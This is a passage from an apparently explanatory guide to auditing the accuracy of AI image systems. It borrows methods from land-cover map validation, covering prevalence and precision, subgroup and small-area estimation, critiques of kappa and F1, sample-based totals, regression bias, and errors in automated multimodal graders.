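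For change, they found 41% precision and 42% recall. Their interpreter had also recorded a second-choice label for hard-to-classify places. When they accepted a match with either label, precision rose to 48% and recall to 63%, so some of the apparent omissions were places where a careful person could have chosen either label. Whoever compiles an inventory of obstacles can likewise mark the doubtful entries, and the auditor can report recall with and without them.

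### How prevalence changes precision

Precision depends on both how common a thing is and how well the system recognises it. In the POPE benchmark from 2023, half of the correct answers are "yes" by design, so a system with the same error rates would have lower precision where the objects it is asked about are present less often.

Neuhaus and Hein tested InternVL2.5-26B, an open model from around the start of 2025. On POPE's original labels, the model correctly said "yes" to 93.5% of the objects that were present and wrongly said "yes" to 14.4% of those that were absent, averaged over the three versions of the test. In ordinary use, far fewer than half of the things one could ask about are present. For example, if someone asks about all 80 of COCO's kinds of object and the photograph contains four of them, the prevalence is 5%.

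In 10,000 questions at that prevalence, the model answers "yes" to about 467 of the 500 where the object is present and about 1,372 of the 9,500 where it is absent. Only 467 of the 1,839 "yes" answers are right, a precision of about 25%. With 5,000 questions of each kind, the same rates give 4,673 right "yes" answers and 722 wrong ones, a precision of about 87%.

In general, if q is the prevalence, r the recall and f the share of absent things that the system wrongly affirms,

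precision = qr / (qr + (1 − q)f)

The table applies this to the same model and compares it with an imaginary system that answers "no" to everything.

| Prevalence | Model's precision | Model's overall accuracy | Overall accuracy of always saying "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 90% | 50% |
| 20% | 62% | 87% | 80% |
| 5% | 25% | 86% | 95% |
| 1% | 6% | 86% | 99% |

At 5% prevalence, the system that always says "no" has an overall accuracy nine percentage points higher than the model's, even though it finds no objects. To reach 90% precision at this prevalence, the model would have to wrongly say "yes" to only about 0.5% of absent objects instead of 14.4%.

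Prevalence can also determine which of two models scores higher. InternVL2.5-78B and the 26B model had almost the same overall accuracy on POPE, at 89.4% and 89.5%. The more cautious 78B model found fewer of the present objects (83.1%) but wrongly reported only 4.3% of the absent ones as present. At a prevalence of 5%, its overall accuracy would be 95%, compared with 86% for the 26B model, and its precision would be about 51%, compared with 25%.

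This assumes that the two rates stay the same when prevalence changes, and they may not. The 26B model wrongly answered yes for 4% of absent objects when POPE's makers had chosen them at random, 15% when they had chosen common objects, and 24% when they had chosen objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. At 5% prevalence, these rates give precisions of about 55%, 24% and 17%. The first figure is probably closest for someone who asks about all 80 kinds of object in turn, because most of them are unlikely to be in the picture. The third is more relevant to someone who asks whether there is a fork beside the plate.

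These figures illustrate the arithmetic and don't describe the best current models. POPE already left models little room to improve in April 2025, when Neuhaus and Hein found that many got more than 90% of both the present and the absent objects right. But even a strong model can have low precision if the object is rare enough. On the corrected labels, Ovis2-4B, the highest-scoring model in their test, found 95.3% of present objects and wrongly affirmed 5.4% of absent ones. At a prevalence of 5%, that would give a precision of only 48%.

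Stehman and Foody's "map relevant" criterion guards against error rates that come from an artificial mix of cases. POPE's balanced questions are a sensible way to compare how well models recognise objects, but users should not expect the same precision and overall accuracy in practice. An auditor who knows the real prevalence can reweight the present and absent cases, as in the table. If the auditor publishes the whole error matrix, users can repeat the calculation for their own mix of inputs, which often differs from the auditor's. Reweighting works only if the absent things in the test resemble the absent things that users ask about.

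### Differences between places, groups and conditions

Accuracy also varies from place to place. Tyukavina and colleagues advise caution in using a map for a region or country when it has been validated only at the global scale, and they encourage users to assess its accuracy themselves in the area they care about. In the Forest Service's maps, for example, the precision of fast loss is 45% in the 48 states and 12% in Hawaii. The Hawaiian figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 22%, but even the upper end is less than half the figure for the 48 states.

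Looking at individual errors can explain such differences. After finishing their estimates, Wickham and colleagues re-examined 50 places where the national map showed shrubland turning into grassland or the reverse. East of the Mississippi, nearly 70% of these changes matched the reference labels, and many of them were on forestry land where people had cut trees and new ones were growing. In west Texas and New Mexico, nearly all of the dozen or so changes were wrong. The land there is mostly grass dotted with small shrubs, and the map had recorded a change where there was none.

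For an AI system, the equivalent of a region may be a country, a language on street signs, a make of camera or a group of patients. Conditions such as darkness, rain and motion blur can matter as much. Suppose 96% of a system's claims about daytime photographs are correct, compared with 60% of its claims about photographs taken at night, and 5% of all its claims concern night photographs. Its overall accuracy is about 94%, which greatly overstates how accurate it is for someone who uses it only at night.

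To assess one group, the auditor starts with the claims in the sample that belong to it, then checks more claims from that group until the margin of error is small enough. The auditor should ideally name the groups in advance. An auditor who calculates 95% confidence intervals for 40 groups should expect about two of the intervals to miss the true value by chance, and the group with the worst result will often look worse than it is.

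A difference in accuracy between groups can also come from the reference labels. Wickham and colleagues had no recent high-resolution imagery for 1,385 of their 3,245 pixels, so their interpreter labelled those from Landsat images, which the mapmakers had also used. They expected the map to do worse on these pixels, but its overall accuracy was about six points higher than on the others. They suggest that the interpreter's long experience made up for the missing imagery, but that alone wouldn't explain why the map did better. A person may also tend to make the same mistakes as the program when both use the same low-resolution image. If so, the map only appeared more accurate on these pixels. The same effect could also explain why an auditor finds that a system does better on low-quality photographs.

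### Groups with too few labels

Checking enough claims in every group soon becomes expensive. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) compares ways of getting better estimates from a small sample, using methods that survey statisticians developed for small geographic areas.

The simplest estimate of a group's accuracy is the *direct estimate*, the share of correct claims among those checked in the group. It is unbiased with random sampling, but with 20 or 30 labels it can easily be ten percentage points off.

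A *model-assisted estimate* adds information that exists for every claim, such as a mark from an automated grader. Suppose people pass 84% of the 50 claims they check in a group. The automated grader passes 94% of the same 50 claims but only 92% of all the claims in the group. The sample seems to have been slightly easier than the group as a whole, so the estimate moves down by two points to 82%. In symbols,

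estimate = y + λ(F − f)

where y is the human pass rate in the sample, f the grader's pass rate in the sample, and F its pass rate for the whole group. The basic version of *prediction-powered inference*, a popular method in AI research, sets λ to 1. This stays unbiased even if the grader is bad, but a bad grader adds noise. The *generalised regression estimator* works out λ from the data and brings it close to zero when the grader's marks are uninformative. As Tyukavina and colleagues note, estimating λ introduces a slight bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

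*Smoothing* goes further and borrows information from other groups. It takes a weighted average of the group's own estimate and a prediction based on all the groups:

smoothed estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × prediction, with w = σ² / (σ² + d)

Here d is the variance of the group's own estimate, and σ² measures how much groups really differ from their predictions. A group with few labels has a large d and a small w, so its result depends mostly on the other groups.

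Suppose graders check 12 claims from one hospital and pass six, while the prediction for such a hospital is 90%, and hospitals typically differ from their predictions by five points. Then d is 0.5 × 0.5 / 12 = 0.021, σ² is 0.0025 and w is about 0.11, so the smoothed estimate is 86%. If the six errors were bad luck, 86% is much closer to the truth than 50%. But if the hospital has an unusual scanner that the system reads badly, smoothing has hidden the problem. If graders had checked 300 claims and passed half, the hospital's own results would count for much more, with w at 0.75 and the estimate at 60%.

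Kawano and colleagues tested these methods on two datasets in which every answer already had a label, so they knew the true figure for each group. Neither dataset contains images, but the methods need only labels and groups. One dataset holds the answers of Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, to 9,324 questions of 34 types. They drew 10% of the questions, about 27 per type, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) in percentage points. The weak extra information was whether a small earlier model had answered each question correctly, and the strong extra information was the share of earlier models that had answered it correctly.

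| Estimate | Weak extra information | Strong extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Generalised regression | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Generalised regression, then smoothing | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, borrowing most from related types | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Prediction-powered inference with weak information did worse than ignoring that information. Smoothing helped in both cases, and the best result achieved most of the improvement that doubling the number of labels would have brought. Most of the gain came from a good prediction for each group, such as how well earlier models had done on that type of question. Pulling every group towards the overall average barely helped. Averaged over all 34 types, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time, but the interval for an unusual type may still be unreliable.

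The second dataset has 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100, divided into 63 groups by model and type of conversation. Direct estimates from a 10% sample, or about 108 ratings per group, had a typical error of 2.5 points. Smoothing them with an automated judge's scores and facts about the conversation, such as response length, cut this to 1.5. In the quarter of groups where the direct estimates were least certain, the average width of the intervals fell from 15 points to 7. The judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.40 with individual ratings, but its group averages had a correlation of 0.93 with the users' averages. A grader that is too unreliable to mark individual claims may therefore still help predict which groups have more errors.

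No method was best in every case. Borrowing the most from related groups helped with Phi-4 but gave a larger error than ordinary smoothing in the best version of the chatbot analysis (1.7 points against 1.5). Kawano and colleagues therefore developed a form of cross-validation that uses only the sample to choose between the estimates. It chose about as well as a method that set aside half of the labels for this, and it estimated the remaining error far more accurately.

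All of these methods rely on a probability sample. Kawano and colleagues made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled. When they analysed the result as if it were a simple random sample, the estimates were biased, and collecting more labels did not help. Prediction-powered inference does not solve this, because it corrects the automated scores using the same unrepresentative labels.

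An auditor who publishes smoothed estimates should give the direct estimate and the number of labels next to each one, so readers can see how much the data from other groups changed it. For the hospital with six errors in 12 claims, neither 50% nor 86% is a safe basis for a decision, so the auditor should check more of its scans.

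## Summary figures and counts that mislead

An audit of ten kinds of claim produces ten precision figures and ten recall figures, and most readers would rather have one number. Several popular single figures hide which errors a system makes, or change even when the system has not. Counts made by adding up a system's outputs, such as the number of photographs that contain a bicycle, can mislead in a similar way.

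The table describes an imaginary observer that says whether a photograph contains a certain object. The observer answers "yes" for 90% of the photographs that contain the object (its recall, or sensitivity) and "no" for 90% of those that don't (its specificity). Only the prevalence of the object changes from row to row.

| Prevalence | Overall accuracy | Precision | Kappa | F1 | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
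| 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 90% | 69% | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 90% | 32% | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

### Kappa

The kappa coefficient is meant to show how much better an observer does than chance:

κ = (O − E) / (1 − E)

Kappa is (O − E) / (1 − E), where O is the observer's overall accuracy (0.90 in both cases here) and E is the accuracy it would get by giving the same numbers of "yes" and "no" answers at random. At 50% prevalence the observer says "yes" half the time, so E is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. At 5% prevalence it says "yes" to 14% of the photographs, 4.5% correctly and 9.5% wrongly. Random answers in those proportions would be right 0.05 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.86 = 82.4% of the time, so kappa is 0.076 / 0.176 = 0.43. Anyone who compared the two kappas would think the observer had become much worse.

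Researchers began using kappa to assess maps in the early 1980s, when they borrowed methods that statisticians had developed for tables of counts. Foody had objected to it by 1992. In *Death to Kappa* (2011), Pontius and Millones called for abolishing it, arguing, as Stehman and Foody report, that it had rarely if ever changed the conclusion of an accuracy assessment. The current CEOS protocol by Tyukavina and colleagues strongly discourages its use.

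Olofsson and colleagues give three reasons for dropping kappa. It understates the chance that a randomly chosen pixel is right, which is what a map's user wants to know. Its correction for chance uses the map's own class proportions, which are not the result of chance. It is also so closely correlated with overall accuracy that reporting both is redundant. The last reason does not always hold, since overall accuracy stays at 90% throughout the table while kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.14. Kappa ranks several maps of one region much as overall accuracy would, because E hardly changes between them. Between regions or test sets, kappa also varies with the mix of classes.

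Stehman and Foody add that nobody can identify which pixels a map got right by chance, and that different models of chance give different corrections. At 5% prevalence, Cohen's model, used above, gives a corrected score of 0.43, while a model that assumes "yes" and "no" are equally likely gives 0.80.

Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, defends correcting for chance, arguing that without it accuracy scores reward guessing, especially when one class is common. Examiners deal with the same problem in multiple-choice tests with four options per question by deducting a third of a mark for each wrong answer, so that guessing earns nothing on average. But Powers considers the usual kappas unsuitable for judging a classifier against the truth, and prefers *informedness*, which is recall plus specificity minus one. It is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect answers, and stays at 0.80 for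 the imaginary observer at any prevalence.

Informedness is therefore a better measure than kappa of how well an observer tells present from absent, but it is a poor guide to whether to believe a "yes". At 5% prevalence, the observer's informedness is 0.80, yet two-thirds of the objects it reports are not there. Precision directly measures the share of reported objects that are present, and recall measures the share of present objects that are reported.

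### Agreement between annotators

Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to compare human raters, and researchers still use it for that. The case for using it is stronger here because raw agreement can be badly misleading. Suppose two graders each pass 95% of claims at random without reading them. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of claims. Two careful graders who each mark 90% of right claims and 90% of wrong claims correctly, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Raw agreement is therefore higher for the random graders, even though their kappa is zero.

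However, kappa also varies with the share of claims that are wrong. The careful pair's kappa is 0.64 if half of the claims are wrong, but 0.25 if 5% are, which is more typical of an audit. Flight and Julious (2015), in *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic*, warn that kappa is highly sensitive to how often raters use each label. They advise also considering other figures, such as raw agreement and the highest kappa possible given how often each rater used each label. They also suggest a kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias, but with two labels this equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so it would again favour the graders who didn't read the claims.

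Agreement on each label is a more informative addition. When 5% of claims are wrong and one careful grader fails a claim, the other also fails it 36% of the time, compared with 5% for the random pair. The careful pair agree on about 90% of passes, so readers can't tell from their 82% overall agreement how seldom they agree about errors. An auditor can show all of this by publishing the full table of one grader's marks against the other's.

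### Quantity and allocation disagreement

Pontius and Millones proposed replacing kappa with two figures that add up to the total error. *Quantity disagreement* is the part of the error that comes from reporting too much of some classes and too little of others. *Allocation disagreement* is the rest, where the totals match but the labels are in the wrong places. With pₖ₊ for the share that the map or system assigns to class k, p₊ₖ for the true share, and pₖₖ for the share that it correctly assigns to k,

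Q = ½ Σ |pₖ₊ − p₊ₖ|

A = Σ min(pₖ₊ − pₖₖ, p₊ₖ − pₖₖ)

Q + A = 1 − overall accuracy

The ½ prevents double counting, since a surplus in one class is always a shortage in another. At 50% prevalence, the imaginary observer misses the object in 5% of all photographs and falsely reports it in another 5%. These errors cancel in the total, so quantity disagreement is zero and allocation disagreement is 10 points. At 5% prevalence, the observer misses the object in 0.5% of photographs and falsely reports it in 9.5%, so quantity disagreement is 9 points and allocation disagreement is 1 point. Overall accuracy is 90% in both cases, but only the 50% case gives a usable count of the photographs that contain the object.

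Both figures are easier to interpret than kappa because they are shares of the population. But they sum over all classes, so common classes can hide errors in a rare one, and Stehman and Foody treat them as a supplement to precision and recall. Like any measure taken from a full error matrix, they also require a closed list of possible answers.

### F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R):

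F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of true reports, FP the number of false ones and FN the number of objects missed. In 1,000 photographs at 5% prevalence, the observer makes 45 true reports and 95 false ones and misses 5 objects, so F1 is 90 / 190 = 0.47.

F1 gives false reports and misses equal weight. A system with 95% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of 0.66, and so does a system with 50% precision and 95% recall. A guard would want the first system because it raises fewer false alarms, while a blind pedestrian would want the second because it misses fewer obstacles. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore accept F1 for comparing maps class by class only when user's and producer's accuracy are reported with it.

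Because F1 ignores correct "no" answers, it also depends on which class counts as positive. In an example from Powers, 80% of the true answers are "yes" and a guesser says "yes" 80% of the time. The guesser's F1 is 0.80, but it falls to 0.20 if "no" is the positive class. In another of his examples, with the same proportions, a system guesses 85% of the time and deliberately answers wrongly the other 15%, and its F1 is still 0.72. On a balanced test such as POPE, answering "yes" to every question gives an F1 of 0.67. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what such simple strategies would score on the same test.

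F1 is easier to defend as a measure of agreement between two annotators, where it equals the agreement on one label described above. F1 can hide the difference between misses and false reports, but that difference doesn't exist here because neither annotator's labels are the truth.

### Normalised matrices

Some analysts alternately rescale the rows and columns of an error matrix until all rows and columns have the same total. They do this to make classes of different sizes easier to compare. The result for the observer at 5% prevalence looks like this.

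| | Actual: object present | Actual: object absent | Normalised: object present | Normalised: object absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer: yes | 4.5% | 9.5% | 45% | 5% |
| Observer: no | 0.5% | 85.5% | 5% | 45% |

The normalised matrix shows a precision of 90% for an observer whose real precision is 32%. It describes an imaginary population in which half of the photographs contain the object. Stehman and Foody call normalising an "egregious violation" of their rule that an error matrix should reflect the region mapped. Normalising also makes precision and recall equal for each class in a two-class matrix like this one, which removes the difference that a user needs to see.

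Machine learning software often has an option to divide each cell of a confusion matrix by the number of examples in its true class. The percentages on the diagonal are then recalls, but readers can't calculate precision from the matrix without knowing how common each class is.

### Averages over unequal test sets

Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 claims right on a test of everyday photographs and 30 of 50 on a test of instrument dials. Averaging the two scores, 95% and 60%, gives 77.5%, while pooling the claims gives 980 of 1,050, or 93.3%.

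Powers objects to simple averages of this kind because each percentage has a different denominator. Precision has to be weighted by the number of reports and recall by the number of things present, and the easiest way to get both right is to add up the tables of counts before calculating anything. But the pooled figure still depends on how many claims each test contained. If dials account for a fifth of what users ask about, the figure users need is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%, which neither method gives. An auditor who doesn't know the users' mix should publish each test's result separately.

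### Fixed pass marks

The 85% accuracy benchmark for maps comes from Anderson's 1971 work on mapping broad classes of land cover over large areas. Stehman and Foody find it well justified for that kind of mapping but list its use elsewhere among the field's bad practices. They want accuracy targets to fit the application and to be set before the analysis. Tyukavina and colleagues likewise say that no single level of accuracy is acceptable for every purpose.

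An accuracy target should depend on how much harm errors do. A hazard warning that is right one time in five may be worth having if each false alarm wastes only a few seconds, but 99% accuracy may be unacceptable for a system that reads drug doses off labels. The kind of error matters too. Stehman and Foody note that confusing two types of forest does less harm in a study of water flow than confusing forest with an artificial surface, although both mistakes lower overall accuracy equally. An auditor can set a separate target for each serious kind of error.

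An output that misses a target can still be useful. For example, a map with low but well-measured accuracy can support good estimates, as long as they aren't made by simply adding up its pixels.

### Why adding up outputs gives the wrong total

To find out how much forest a country has lost, it seems natural to count the pixels that a map labels as forest loss and multiply by the area of a pixel. Someone with a large photograph archive might likewise count the images that a model says contain a bicycle. Both counts include false reports and leave out what the map or model missed:

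true total = reported total − false reports + misses

The count is right only when the number of false reports equals the number of misses, and equal error rates do not guarantee this. If 5,000 of 100,000 photographs contain the object, and the imaginary observer has a 10% error rate both when the object is present and when it is absent, it misses the object in 500 photographs and falsely reports it in 9,500. It therefore reports the object in 14,000 photographs instead of 5,000. Its errors would cancel only if half the photographs contained the object.

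The count is also unreliable for showing trends. If the true number rises from 5,000 to 6,000, the observer's count rises from 14,000 to 14,800, so a 20% increase looks like an increase of less than 6%.

The errors can be large. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, cite work by Bastin and colleagues in which people examined high-resolution images of the world's drylands. The resulting forest estimate was 40% to 47% higher than earlier estimates from maps.

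Mapmakers can adjust a map until its pixel count matches a better estimate, for example by changing the score above which a pixel counts as forest loss. Tyukavina and colleagues point out that this balances the errors without removing them, and only at the scale where the match was made. A map adjusted to match a country's total may therefore still give wrong totals for individual provinces.

### Estimating the total from a sample

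The remedy is to let reference labels supply the count and use the map or model only to organise the sample. Suppose an auditor draws 200 of the 14,000 photographs to which the observer said "yes" and 400 of the 86,000 to which it said "no". People find the object in 64 of the 200 and in 2 of the 400. The estimated total is

14,000 × 64/200 + 86,000 × 2/400 = 4,480 + 430 = 4,910

with a 95% margin of about ±1,090. The truth was 5,000, and the raw count was 14,000.

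This is the weighted average for a stratified sample again, with the share of each group that belongs to a class in place of the share that is correct. If the map assigns a share Wᵢ of the population to class i, and the reference labels put nᵢₖ of the nᵢ units sampled from it in class k, the total share of k and its standard error are:

p̂ₖ = Σ Wᵢ nᵢₖ / nᵢ

SE(p̂ₖ) = √( Σ Wᵢ² (nᵢₖ/nᵢ)(1 − nᵢₖ/nᵢ) / (nᵢ − 1) )

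Multiplying the estimated proportion and its standard error by the total area, or the total number of photographs, gives the estimated area or count and its standard error. If the reference labels are right, a bad map makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Olofsson and colleagues work through an invented example, a map of forest change between 2000 and 2010 that covers 900,000 hectares in 30-metre pixels. They sample 640 pixels, using the four map classes as strata, and three analysts inspect each pixel. The columns under "Reference" show what the analysts found.

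| Map class | Mapped area (ha) | Pixels sampled | Reference: deforestation | Reference: forest gain | Reference: stable forest | Reference: stable non-forest | Hectares per sampled pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 18,000 | 75 | 66 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 240 |
| Forest gain | 13,500 | 75 | 0 | 55 | 8 | 12 | 180 |
| Stable forest | 288,000 | 165 | 1 | 0 | 153 | 11 | 1,745 |
| Stable non-forest | 580,500 | 325 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 313 | 1,786 |

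The estimated area of deforestation comes from the first reference column. The 66 pixels that the map got right represent 240 hectares each, or 15,840 in all. The one pixel mapped as stable forest adds 1,745 hectares, and the two mapped as stable non-forest add 3,572. The total is 21,158 hectares (with rounding), about 18% more than the map shows. The same method gives the areas of the other classes.

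| Class | Mapped area (ha) | Estimated area (ha) | 95% margin (ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deforestation | 18,000 | 21,158 | ±6,158 |
| Forest gain | 13,500 | 11,686 | ±3,756 |
| Stable forest | 288,000 | 285,770 | ±15,510 |
| Stable non-forest | 580,500 | 581,386 | ±16,282 |

The map's overall accuracy is 95%, and its quantity disagreement is less than half a percentage point. Readers can't tell from either figure that the deforestation total might be off by a sixth or more.

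### How three pixels can decide the result

Only three of the 69 deforested pixels in the sample lie outside the area mapped as deforestation. Each of the three represents more than seven times as much land as a sampled pixel inside that area, so together they contribute 25% of the estimated area of deforestation and 95% of its variance. They are also why the recall estimate of 75% has a margin of error of ±21 points, while the precision estimate of 88% has a margin of only ±7.

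If the sample had included no omissions, the estimate would have been 15,840 hectares, with a margin of about ±1,330. The map would have appeared to show too much deforestation instead of too little, and the narrow interval would have looked more trustworthy. If omissions are as common in the two large strata as the sample suggests, about one sample in 20 would contain none. An auditor who finds few or no omissions in a large stratum should therefore distrust a narrow interval.

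A single mistaken reference label can have a similar effect. If an analyst mislabeled one stable non-forest pixel as deforestation, the estimate would rise by 1,786 hectares, a tenth of the mapped area. Labels in large strata therefore deserve the most careful checking.

The sample should also be divided in a way that suits estimating the total. Olofsson and colleagues compared several ways of dividing theirs when they planned it. Giving all four strata the same number of pixels had the lowest expected standard error for the map's precision on deforestation, but the highest for the deforested area, at 4,035 hectares. The split they chose put more pixels in the large stable classes and lowered the expected error for the area to 3,138 hectares. Someone counting photographs would likewise need to check many of those where the model found nothing.

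Olofsson and colleagues conclude that the map underestimated deforestation by 3,158 hectares, but the evidence for this is weak because the confidence interval for the sample-based estimate, 15,000 to 27,316 hectares, includes the mapped figure of 18,000. Stehman and Foody suggest comparing pixel counting with sample-based estimation by mean squared error, which is variance plus the square of the bias. Pixel counting has no sampling variance, so it could be more accurate than a small sample if the map's bias were small enough. In this example the standard error is about 3,140 hectares, almost the same as the apparent bias, so the data are not enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth. The sample still has the advantage of providing a margin of error, which pixel counting does not.

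The map still saved a lot of work. A simple random sample of 640 pixels, analysed without the map, would have had a standard error of about 5,400 hectares, and it would have needed nearly three times as many pixels to match the precision of the stratified sample.

### Regressions on predicted data

Researchers also use maps and model outputs to study relationships, such as whether forests disappear faster near roads. They usually fit a *regression*, whose coefficients estimate how much one quantity changes with another when the others are held constant. Errors in the outputs can distort these coefficients even when the totals are right.

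Suppose a city wants to know whether people park fewer bicycles on leafy streets, and it uses a model to detect bicycles in street photographs. Bicycles actually appear in 30% of the photographs of each kind of street, leafy and open. The model never reports a bicycle that isn't there, but it detects 90% of the bicycles on open streets and only 60% on leafy ones, where branches hide them. It therefore reports bicycles in 27% of the open-street photographs and 18% of the leafy ones. A regression on this output would wrongly suggest that trees deter cyclists, and adding more photographs would make the false result look more certain.

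Purely random errors cause trouble as well if they affect the explanatory variable. With one such variable, random noise shrinks the coefficient by the factor

σ² / (σ² + τ²)

where σ² is the variance of the true values and τ² that of the noise. If the two are equal, the coefficient is half what it should be. Random noise in the outcome doesn't bias the coefficient of a linear regression, though it makes the estimate less precise.

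Lu and colleagues tested how much errors in maps distort regressions, using US data on house prices and forest cover. They had map predictions and reference values for tens of thousands of grid cells, so they could calculate the true coefficients. When regressions used the predictions, the coefficients were off by between −18.9% and +64.3%, where a minus sign means too close to zero. All but one of the 95% confidence intervals missed the true value. The intervals were narrow because the maps supplied so many data points, and they did not account for errors in the maps.

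A highly accurate map can still bias the analyses that use it. In simulations, Lu and colleagues distorted a population map so that it understated high values, as machine-learning predictions often do. The map still had an R² of 0.92, meaning that it accounted for 92% of the variation in the true values, but using it nearly doubled the estimated effect of population on forest cover. When they instead added random noise until R² fell to 0.68, the estimated effect shrank to about half its true size. Analysts who don't know what kind of error a map contains can't tell in which direction it will bias their results.

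Prediction-powered inference can correct this with a random sample of reference labels, much as it corrects the estimate of a group's accuracy. The analyst runs the regression on all the predictions, then on the predictions for the sampled places, and then on the reference labels for those places. The second result minus the third estimates the bias, which the analyst subtracts from the first result.

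Lu and colleagues use a version that gives the predictions less weight when they are poor. With 500 labelled cells in each of the two American studies, the corrected intervals contained all the true coefficients and were narrower than intervals from the labels alone. Across these studies and two others, on deforestation in the Amazon and tree cover in the United States, adding the predictions helped as much as having 1.2 to 16.7 times as many labels.

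In the Amazon study, the map alone indicated that places further from rivers had significantly less deforestation. But the intervals calculated from the labels, with or without the map, included zero, so there may be no such relationship.

The labelled places must be a probability sample here too. If the model's developers used them for training or tuning, the correction will be too small. Lu and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a map also publish such a sample and explain how they drew it. Companies that sell image-labelling models could do the same, although the sample would have to come from the images the buyer wants to study.

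## Correcting for errors in graders and reference labels

The usual accuracy formulas treat every reference label as true, so the measured accuracy can be far off when some labels are wrong. An auditor who knows the error rate of the labels or of an automated grader can often correct the measurement.

### What wrong labels do to the results

Suppose a class covers 0.5% of a map, and labellers are right 80% of the time, whether or not the class is present. Of 100,000 sampled places, 500 belong to the class. The labellers recognise 400 of them but also report the class in 19,900 of the other 99,500 places. The class therefore appears to cover 20.3% of the map, about 40 times its real share. Tyukavina and colleagues take this deliberately extreme case from Foody, along with a milder one in which the labels are 95% accurate.

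An example of the milder case is a set of 1,000 photographs, 200 of which show a bicycle. A system correctly reports a bicycle in 180 of those 200 and wrongly reports one in 80 others, so its recall is 90% and its precision is 69.2%. Graders who are right 95% of the time label 230 photographs as showing a bicycle, 190 correctly and 40 wrongly. The system reported a bicycle in 175 of those 230, so its recall appears to be only 76.1%. Most of the drop comes from the 40 photographs wrongly labeled as showing a bicycle, because the system correctly reported no bicycle in 36 of them and each counts as a miss. Precision hardly changes, at 67.3%.

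These errors are independent, which means that the system is no more likely to be wrong where the label is wrong. With two possible answers, a system with accuracy a and labels with accuracy r then agree on a share of cases equal to

ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

In the bicycle example this is 86%, although the system is right 90% of the time. Independent label errors make any system that is right more than half the time look less accurate than it is, because most of them affect correct answers.

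Shared errors instead make the system look better than it is. If all the wrong labels fell on photographs that the system also got wrong, the system and the labels would agree on 95% of cases.

A grader related to the system under test is likely to share its errors. A model that mistakes a scooter for a motorcycle in a photograph will probably accept "there is a motorcycle" when it grades the description. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini answer 180 hard questions about images, then had 14 models, including GPT-5.4 mini, judge the answers. GPT-5.4 mini accepted 157 answers, but 84 were right, so its grading would put its accuracy at 87% instead of 47%. It rejected 17 of the 96 wrong answers, fewer than any other grader. Google's Gemini 3 Flash accepted about the same share of right answers but rejected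 39 of the wrong ones. Shared mistakes may not fully explain this difference, since GPT-5.4 mini was also much worse than Gemini 3 Flash at answering the questions.

### How often automated graders are wrong about images

A grader's sensitivity is the share of correct claims it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong claims it rejects. Both depend heavily on whether the grader has to look at the image.

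A grader that receives a written statement of what the image shows only has to compare the answer with that statement. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini graded answers this way, and one author reviewed 719 of its marks and accepted 718. The review did not test whether the written statements were right, and a person who reviews an existing mark may accept it too readily. Still, current models seem able to do this kind of grading well, but somebody first has to write an accurate statement for every image.

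Cai and colleagues gave their graders only the image, the question and the answer. The questions concerned medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. The table shows results for six of the 14 graders and the average for all 14, first for answers alone and then for the same answers with a plausible explanation.

| Grader | Right answers passed | Wrong answers failed | Right answers passed, with explanation | Wrong answers failed, with explanation |
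|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 61.5% | 89.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.9% | 40.6% | 92.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.5% | 35.4% | 91.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.4% | 28.1% | 83.3% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 92.9% | 17.7% | 95.2% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3% | 40.6% | 95.2% | 17.7% |
| Average of 14 | 76.7% | 42.4% | 87.4% | 29.7% |

Even the best grader passed more than a third of the wrong answers. Because there were only 96 wrong answers, the rates measured on them have a margin of error of up to 10 points, so the improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro could be due to chance. The questions were also hard, and the graders themselves answered only 52% of them correctly on average. The graders would probably do better on claims such as "there are two cars".

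The explanations made most graders more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but did not clearly change how well graders told right answers from wrong ones. After seeing a plausible explanation, a grader accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had previously called "definitely incorrect". Irrelevant generic text did not have this effect. An auditor should therefore show the grader only the claim, not the system's reasoning.

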